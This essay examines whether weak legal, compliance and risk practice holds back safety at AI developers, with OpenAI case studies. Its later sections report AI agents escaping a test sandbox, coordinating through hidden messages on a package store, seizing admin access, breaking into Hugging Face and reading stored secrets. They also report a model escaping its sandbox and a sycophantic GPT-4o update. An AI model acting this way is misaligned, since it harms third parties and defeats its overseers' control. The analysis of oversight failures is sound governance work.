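# Whether weak legal, compliance and risk-management practice holds back safety work at AI developers

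## What these functions do, and what it would mean for them to hold safety back

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies employ researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in models and for ways to prevent it. Their findings protect people only if someone with the power to delay a release or switch off a system hears about them and acts. In older industries, lawyers, compliance staff, risk managers and internal auditors do much of the work of getting warnings to that person. Several AI developers grew quickly out of research groups, and one explanation for their safety failures is that they never built these departments properly. Other explanations blame competition, company leaders, or testing methods that are still too immature to rely on. The right remedy depends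 on which explanation is correct, because a company that lacks good tests gains little from hiring auditors.

### The four functions and the board

The lawyers in a company's legal function advise it on its duties and liability and defend it in disputes. Because their client is the company, these tasks can conflict. A lawyer may tell a manager that a danger calls for action and also advise care about how anyone describes it in writing. The compliance function checks that the company follows the law and its own written rules. At a frontier developer, the most important of those rules are in the safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Risk management is the routine work of finding, rating, reducing and tracking what could go wrong, with a named person responsible for each risk. Internal auditors test whether the controls work and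 report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they examine.

These jobs are usually organized under the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes the standard version. In this version, the first line is the teams that build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security and similar fields, who advise and challenge the product teams. The third is internal audit. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering. In July 2026 the IIA replaced its older paper on the model with a statement aimed mainly at boards, which it lists among its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

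It matters for AI that, in the plain version of the model, an executive or the board can stop a product but risk and compliance staff and auditors cannot. Risk and compliance staff are part of management and, in the older paper's phrase, "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Auditors are independent, and they protect that independence by making no management decisions. A company that wants its risk officer to have a veto has to write one into its rules.

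The board usually oversees these functions through a risk or audit committee. Its members are mostly outside directors who work part-time and get most of their information from the executives. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) argues that these directors need support from inside the company that is independent of the executives, and that internal audit provides it.

Schuett also worked out who would fill each role at an AI company. In the first line, research leads and product managers are responsible for the risks of their own projects, and the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer above them is responsible for the risks overall. In the second line, a chief risk officer runs the process that checks them. The legal and compliance team belongs to the first line if it can make decisions and to the second if it only writes opinions. Schuett advises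 against giving the second-line role to technical safety or ethics teams because they rarely regard risk management as their responsibility, so a company may have excellent safety researchers but no risk function.

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that any AI company had adopted the model. The big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected the risks AI poses to society, and the smaller research laboratories usually had none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credited none of twelve developers with a central risk function.

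The model is popular, but it is uncertain whether it would help them. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Banks' risk departments also did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, though a defender of the model could reply that the banks ran them badly.

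### One warning, from the engineer to the board

A hypothetical case shows where each function is involved. Eight days before a model's release, an engineer finds that it writes working code to disable a water plant's alarms when the request is phrased as a maintenance ticket. The standard tests had missed this.

The engineer tells the research lead, and both of them belong to the first line. The lead is the risk owner, so the lead must rate the danger and enter it in the risk register, the company's central log of what could go wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what an entry should contain, including the owner's name, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the measurements that track it, and a plan with dates. If the lead decides that the maintenance-ticket trick is a curiosity and writes nothing down, nobody else in the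 company hears the warning or has a chance to act on it.

Suppose the lead does record the finding. A risk manager reads the entry, asks why the lead rated it "moderate", and requests two further tests. A compliance officer checks the finding against the safety framework to see whether it crosses a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. A lawyer advises on whether any statute requires the company to report it and what liability a release would create. None of these people can halt the launch, but they can escalate the warning, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act on it. The chief risk officer takes it to the company's top leadership.

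Decision rights are the written rules on who may approve, pause or stop an activity. In this company they give the decision to the chief technology officer, who now has the test results, the risk officer's objection and the launch plan. Campos and colleagues would keep the risk officer out of the decision because, in their view, a person who advises on a risk should not also decide whether to take it. If the technology officer orders a new filter, change control requires someone to review, approve and log any change to the live system, so that no team quietly switches the filter off later to please a customer. If the technology officer decides to launch anyway, the risk officer needs a route to the board's risk committee. The committee can question the executives, and the full board can overrule or replace them.

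Internal audit comes last, perhaps months later. An auditor takes a sample of old warnings, including this one, checks how long each took to reach someone who could act, and reports to the board's audit committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for internal audit teams at AI developers.

### What "constrained" means

The route has three links. Someone has to notice the danger, someone has to escalate it, and someone with authority has to act. If each chance is conditional on the link before it, then

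chance of stopping the danger = chance of noticing × chance of escalating × chance of acting.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Company | Noticed | Escalated | Acted on | Danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Better escalation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% |
| Leaders who seldom act | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
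| The same leaders, better escalation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1% |
| Poor tests | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The same tests, better escalation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |

At the starting point, flawless safety tests would stop only 2.5 more dangers in every hundred, while better escalation would stop 18 more. In general, perfecting a link multiplies the result by one divided by that link's present value, so perfecting a link at 0.9 raises the total by only about 11%, while perfecting one at 0.5 doubles it. Weak internal practice constrains safety work when a company's researchers find the dangers but most of the available gain lies in what happens to the findings afterwards.

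The lower rows show how the claim could be wrong. Where leaders seldom act, or where tests miss four dangers in five, better escalation still brings the same proportional improvement but adds only about four percentage points. Even at the starting values, raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 gives the same 40.5% as improving escalation, so the arithmetic doesn't show that escalation is the main constraint.

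In practice, the links also affect one another. Staff who have watched managers ignore three warnings may not send a fourth. This is one reason researchers study safety culture, the shared habits that affect whether people report problems and whether managers act on them. Requiring staff to escalate every concern may also do harm if it causes managers to miss a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. Some safety work doesn't depend on these links at all. A better training method, for example, can make a model safer without anyone having to stop anything.

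### Competition, leaders and immature tests

The heads of AI companies tend to blame the race between their companies for holding safety back. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. That comparison may be too hopeful, because a company just behind the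 leaders might not want mutual restraint at all, and might welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake.

On this account, a stronger compliance department would change little. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company's main reason was that less careful developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. Even an excellent compliance officer could have enforced the old commitment only until the company's leadership changed it.

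Still, competition explains some failures much better than others. It explains why a company declines to stop training altogether, a decision its most senior people make knowing the risks. Amodei and Pachocki did not need anyone to escalate the general danger to them. Competition is a poor explanation for why a particular bug report sits unread in one team's queue, or why two managers each believe the other has approved a release. Fixing those problems takes little time, and a company can do it without waiting for its rivals.

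Leaders may also overrule sound advice without pressure from a rival, because they think the danger is small or trust their own judgment over the risk officer's. In such a case, the legal, compliance and risk functions have done their jobs by warning the chief executive and recording their objections. More lawyers would add to the record without changing the decision. A veto might change it, and so might a board with its own source of information, since the board can, as Schuett notes, replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profits ahead of safety.

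This explanation overlaps with the one about weak functions, because executives and directors decide whether the company has a chief risk officer, how many people that officer employs and what they may see. If a chief executive never fills the post, that is a leadership choice, but an outsider will see a weak department. For most purposes, asking whether the department could have resisted the same chief executive, had it existed, is more useful than trying to separate the two explanations.

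The hardest argument for advocates of better process to answer is that the science is immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard stages of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems by cause: scientists do not yet agree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies have not done what people already know how to do. A weak internal function is the obvious cause only in the third group. The same topic can fall into more than one group. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for foreseeing how people might misuse a general-purpose model are immature, but that most organisations also fail to list the possible misuses systematically, which requires no scientific breakthrough.

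The science lacks a reliable way to show that a safety rule keeps AI risk below a chosen limit. In US aviation, the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For AI, Campos and colleagues offer a rule that they label as fictional: if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must hold a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A compliance officer can check the score and an auditor can check the security, but neither can check that meeting the rule keeps the chance of damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that such links remain hard to establish, so a company could follow a rule like this exactly and be no safer.

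Poor tests are a good reason to be modest about what any department can certify, but a weaker reason not to have one. When a result is unclear, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead, and a company with poor tests needs to know who that is at least as much as a company with good ones.

### When compliance turns into paperwork

Critics also worry that a stronger function could leave a company no safer, or even make things worse. Campos and colleagues warn that risk processes can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a committee has no influence, or when staff log an objection after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could not have changed anything. Schuett collects similar complaints about the three lines model from other industries. Several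 layers of checking can lead everyone to think someone else is in charge, and risk staff may not realise that they see only what the product teams choose to show them. Filling in forms also takes time, and at an AI developer the people who know enough to do it are often the safety researchers.

Governance maturity is the degree to which a company defines, staffs, follows and checks its risk duties, rather than merely writing them down. Low maturity is common well outside AI. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had mature coordination between those functions. Many firms operate with loose coordination, though most of them make less dangerous products, so finding it at an AI developer does not by itself show that it caused a safety failure.

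Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to report how often someone used a stop, but they warn against treating the count as a score, since a high count may reflect either vigilance or sloppy work earlier in the process. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before any stop became necessary, is more informative.

### What to ask of a case

To tell the explanations apart in a particular case, it helps to ask who knew about the problem, who had authority to stop it, and whether a stronger function would probably have changed the outcome.

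If nobody at the company knew about a safety problem, the fault probably lies in the tests rather than in risk management, unless a competent risk manager would have asked for a test that nobody ran. If an engineer knew and the person with authority did not, escalation failed, which is the clearest kind of evidence that internal practice held safety back. Uncertainty inside the company about who had the authority also suggests this. If the person in charge knew everything and went ahead, leadership or competition is the likelier explanation, and a stronger legal, compliance or risk function would have mattered only if it could veto the decision or report directly to the board.

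The last of the three questions is the easiest to abuse, because with hindsight anyone can imagine a department strong enough to have prevented anything. To guard against this, "stronger" has to mean something definite, such as a named risk owner or a second signature on a release, while the executives and competitors stay the same. Outcomes also mislead, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out fine. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead judge the decision by whether people disclosed the evidence and stated the uncertainty, whether someone answered the warning in writing, and whether the critic came to no harm for raising it.

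Outsiders can seldom see all of that. Most of what the public knows about a developer's internal controls comes from the developer. Anthropic's new framework adds regular public reports on risk, but Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review begins only under narrow conditions. The rest comes largely from lawsuits, leaks, regulators and people who have resigned, sometimes angrily. These sources are valuable, but they start from something that went wrong, so they miss successes such as a risk manager persuading a team to delay a launch by two weeks.

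Public cases are therefore much better evidence of how a warning got lost than of how often warnings get lost. To use invented figures again, if one developer stopped 95 of 100 dangerous releases and another stopped 5 of 10, each would leave five failures for newspapers to report. Telling the two developers apart would require the figures that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish: how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, and how many changed as a result.

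## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: release approvals and staff exit agreements

The public knows more about internal approvals at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, than at any other developer, because its leaders fell out and then had to testify, but the evidence is uneven. Most of what is known about its model approvals in 2022 and 2023 comes from directors and executives who had lost trust in the chief executive, Sam Altman. They spoke first in interviews and later under oath, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. The evidence on the exit agreements includes signed papers. The main source on a faulty update in April 2025 is OpenAI's own account of its mistake.

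### The safety board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, a key investor, ran a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole organisation.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of insider accounts collected by the reporter Keach Hagey, describes two lapses. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023. Windows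 Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

If the accounts are accurate, the India test broke an existing rule. Someone at Microsoft knew about it and, according to Hagey, Altman did too. The committee could have refused permission if anyone had asked for it, but the directors couldn't object to a test they hadn't heard about. A compliance officer at OpenAI would have had little power over Microsoft's staff. A technical lock that kept GPT-4 from outside users until someone logged the committee's approval might have worked better, though Microsoft would have had to agree to it. The misreported approvals would have been easier to prevent. If a secretary had sent the committee's minutes straight to the directors, they could have seen that it had approved one enhancement, not three.

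The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 announced in November 2023, later came up in court. In May 2026, jurors watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer during the dispute. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman testified the following week and rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

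Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same allegation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023, but his knowledge came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says that she supplied the screenshots and that he never spoke to Kwon. He also says he does not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board, or whether Altman opposed sending it there. TokenFeed, a news digest and a weak source, reports that Murati sent the model through the board anyway. The sworn evidence is therefore one person's account of two conversations. It is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different answers, but weaker evidence of why they did.

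By Murati's account, Altman's statement would have let GPT-4 Turbo bypass the rule, and she exposed the problem by checking with Kwon. She got a usable answer from the legal function when she asked, but the process was weak because an exemption could be granted by word of mouth. If the company had required its general counsel to sign every exemption, Altman's word would not have been enough, and Murati would not have needed to be suspicious. It is unclear whether this would have prevented any harm, since none of the testimony suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

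### What the directors knew

Toner said on a podcast, as Fortune (2024) reported, that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning its own directors. She also said Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. Neither mentions a rule that required managers to tell the directors before a launch. If there was no such rule, the problem was a gap in OpenAI's rules, unlike in the India test, which broke an existing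 rule.

The directors may also have known little about the models. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safeguards.

By the autumn of 2023 the independent directors were gathering evidence against their chief executive, Altman, through private messages. Sutskever testified that they asked him for screenshots, and that most or all of those he used in his memo came from Murati. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". Sutskever did not interview the other people named in the memo, and he does not recall the directors talking about interviewing them.

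An internal auditor could have collected the safety board's approvals, asked Kwon what he had told Altman, and reported to the directors within weeks. Nobody in these accounts did this. This is the episode's strongest evidence that the lack of an internal audit function made a difference, because a competent auditor could have checked the disputed facts without any scientific breakthrough.

The directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Despite her complaints, Murati testified that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return and later called the process "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience. Directors in conflict with management need a lawyer who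 represents the board. Toner recalled that an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her fiduciary duties, a director's legal duties to the organisation, unless she resigned at once, according to Fortune (2023).

Better records might have let the directors explain why they removed Altman, and some employees might then have hesitated before threatening to leave. But an audit report would not have taken away the staff's power to quit or the investors' influence. The directors had the formal authority to remove him and used it, but they could not keep him from returning.

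The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. The directors who led the process later said that the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the review found a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing. The new directors rejected the claims of Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove Altman, but Toner's account of why he was fired is compatible with the review's finding. She had said in December 2023 that the firing was about trust, not AI safety, and in 2026 she testified that the trouble included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety approvals, without believing that any particular model is dangerous.

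A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not decide who was right about the safety board.

A month after the firing, OpenAI published new approval rules. A Safety Advisory Group would review every safety report and send it to the company's leaders and directors at the same time. The leaders would decide, and the directors could reverse the decision, according to ETV Bharat. Sending the reports to both at once addresses the problem Toner described, since the directors no longer depend on the chief executive for the reviewers' conclusions. In May 2024 the company announced a Safety and Security Committee of directors to oversee major releases, according to OpenAI (2025). An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general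 gave the committee explicit power to halt a major release.

These rules came under pressure early. Sources told reporters that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, its main model of May 2024, before the safety team began its tests, and that the team then had less than a week to finish them. A spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that month and wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products", as quoted in Nolan (2025), *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. If the sources are right, commercial pressure explains this episode better than a weak risk department does, because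 the reviewers ran their tests but the people above them had already chosen the launch date.

### The exit agreements

In the same month, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her description of these terms.

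The company's leverage was vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that employees had already earned. This equity could be worth millions of dollars at a private company growing as fast as OpenAI, and could make up much of a person's wealth. Under the separation letter that Piper obtained, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Gizmodo reports that some had only a week to decide. Kwon and Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement.

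Altman apologised, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have (Fortune, 2024). Piper also obtained documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. They make his claim that he didn't know harder to accept, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. OpenAI then emailed former employees to release them from the terms and said it would never take away vested equity.

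In July 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. The law gives some protection to people who make such reports, but a former employee has to know about it and be willing to rely on it against a company with far more lawyers.

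The threat of losing equity could keep former staff quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and no one has shown that it did. Suppose, using invented figures, that a former researcher holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel it if she publicly criticises a launch. Her expected loss from speaking is $200,000, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. She therefore stays quiet, and the company never has to enforce the clause. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had signed to avoid losing his vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him, which many people could not afford to do.

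The secrecy clause made this worse. Nobody could mention the agreement, so regulators and journalists had no reason to discount the silence of departing staff. An outsider who saw twenty researchers leave a company and heard no complaints would naturally conclude that they had few. She could have inferred very little from their silence if she had known that all twenty stood to lose their savings by complaining.

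Those who signed the papers were in a position to know the terms, and each of them could have objected. The legal function protected the company from criticism quite effectively, and a larger team of the same lawyers might have written a tighter contract. Its weakness seems to have been the lack of someone with a duty to check contracts against whistleblower law and OpenAI's stated mission, and a way to take objections to the directors if the executives dismissed them. Such a person would probably have made a difference, because the problem was clear from the text of the contracts and OpenAI dropped the terms within days of their becoming public. Immature science was not a cause, and competition explains little, because OpenAI did not need to silence its former staff to keep up with its rivals.

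Fear of speaking up continued after the agreements ended. In October 2026, safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns, while the company alleged a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

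OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

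In an example with invented numbers of how harmless changes can add up, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The honest answer stays ahead after one shift of 0.2 in the weights, but a second shift of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead. A team that tested each shift alone would have found no problem.

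OpenAI did test the combined model, and its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version, but people often enjoy flattery, so the result was less reassuring than it looked. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and researchers were studying related problems.

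Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and shipped the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the older version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

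The warning was vague, but it reached the people who could stop the launch, so the failure was in their judgement rather than in escalation. The rules had made that misjudgement easier. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. A compliance officer checking the update against the written rules would have approved it. A risk manager might have done better by asking which test covered sycophancy, a danger colleagues had been discussing for months. With an ordinary risk register, sycophancy would have had an owner and a measurement before April. That would probably have improved the odds of catching the problem, although methods for measuring such behaviour were at an early stage and a first test might have missed it.

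Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned to test some updates early with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle changes. OpenAI did not say in the published changes who gives the approval, or whether testers can take their doubts to anyone else if the company overrules them.

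## OpenAI, 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. Some of its staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July, but the tests continued.

The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published in August. It comes from the company at fault, but outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, a common arrangement that can help a company keep investigation documents confidential.

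The main test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, using software tools and working for long stretches without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its customer products to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct access to the internet.

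The agents still needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store. They found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the commercial version, also took part.

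### From the first sighting to the disclosure

The messages began on 12 May, during a training run, when an agent left a note asking whether another agent had a file it lacked. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store. Around then, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed.

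On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, but OpenAI's responders found the evidence only on 5 July.

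The agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found an administrator account that no employee had created. They shut the store down, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July, with the known weaknesses blocked. That day OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

The responders now knew that models under test had seized part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their leaders did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The leaders could therefore treat the episode as a software fault that engineers had fixed, even though agents in separate runs had also helped one another to get out. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what that person had read.

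By the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they soon used a separate flaw that the rebuild had not fixed. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its live systems, ran their own code there and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice, and when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

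The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover its part in the intrusion came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned odd activity in its own systems. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, from one of OpenAI's cloud services. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and regulators and members of Congress then asked questions. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The public disclosure came two days after the alert, so the company could move quickly once its executives knew what had happened.

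### The employees who asked for closer monitoring

Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said that no extra security followed. According to The Straits Times' summary of its response, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

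The reporters saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the warning reached people with authority. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two employees, who spoke anonymously.

This failure differed from the one in June and July because the employees successfully escalated their concern, but the executives put the release date first. A larger compliance department reporting to the same executives would probably have received the same answer. A risk officer with a route to the directors' Safety and Security Committee might have done better, since the directors could have asked why the executives let a launch date decide a question about monitoring.

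OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the two employees were asking for similar monitoring, the executives turned down a measure that could have given staff time to prevent the intrusion. But a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and on 27 June the on-call staff had an alert and advised against stopping.

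凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, quotes employees who say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that some staff were raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022. These accounts agree with the emails, which were written before the intrusion. The timing matters because people tend to remember their warnings better after a disaster.

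Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, wants OpenAI's management replaced. That would be the right remedy if deadlines were the only cause, but the executives who answered the emails may not have been told about the sightings in May and June. If the reports stayed with the on-call staff, more cautious executives couldn't have acted on them either.

### Escalation, deadlines, engineering and training

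The restart is the main evidence that escalation was poor. Suppose OpenAI had kept a single log of its models' strange behaviour and required one named person to read it before approving a restart. On 7 July that person would have seen entries for forbidden internet access in May, a message board in June and a seized package store two days earlier. Anyone who read those three entries together would very likely have asked further questions before resuming the tests.

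A delay alone would only have postponed the intrusion. But if staff had used the time to read the agents' messages, they would have had good reason to cut the agents off from the package store altogether, as they did on 20 July. Neither step would have required a new scientific method, so a stronger internal function would probably have changed the outcome.

The people running OpenAI's internal products had also learned that persistent models look for ways out of a sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a persistent model that staff were using internally. The model was told to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, built a monitor that watched whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. It published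 this account on 20 July, the day its responders connected their own models to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had not given its research tests the same protection, although carrying a lesson from one team to another is an ordinary task for a risk manager.

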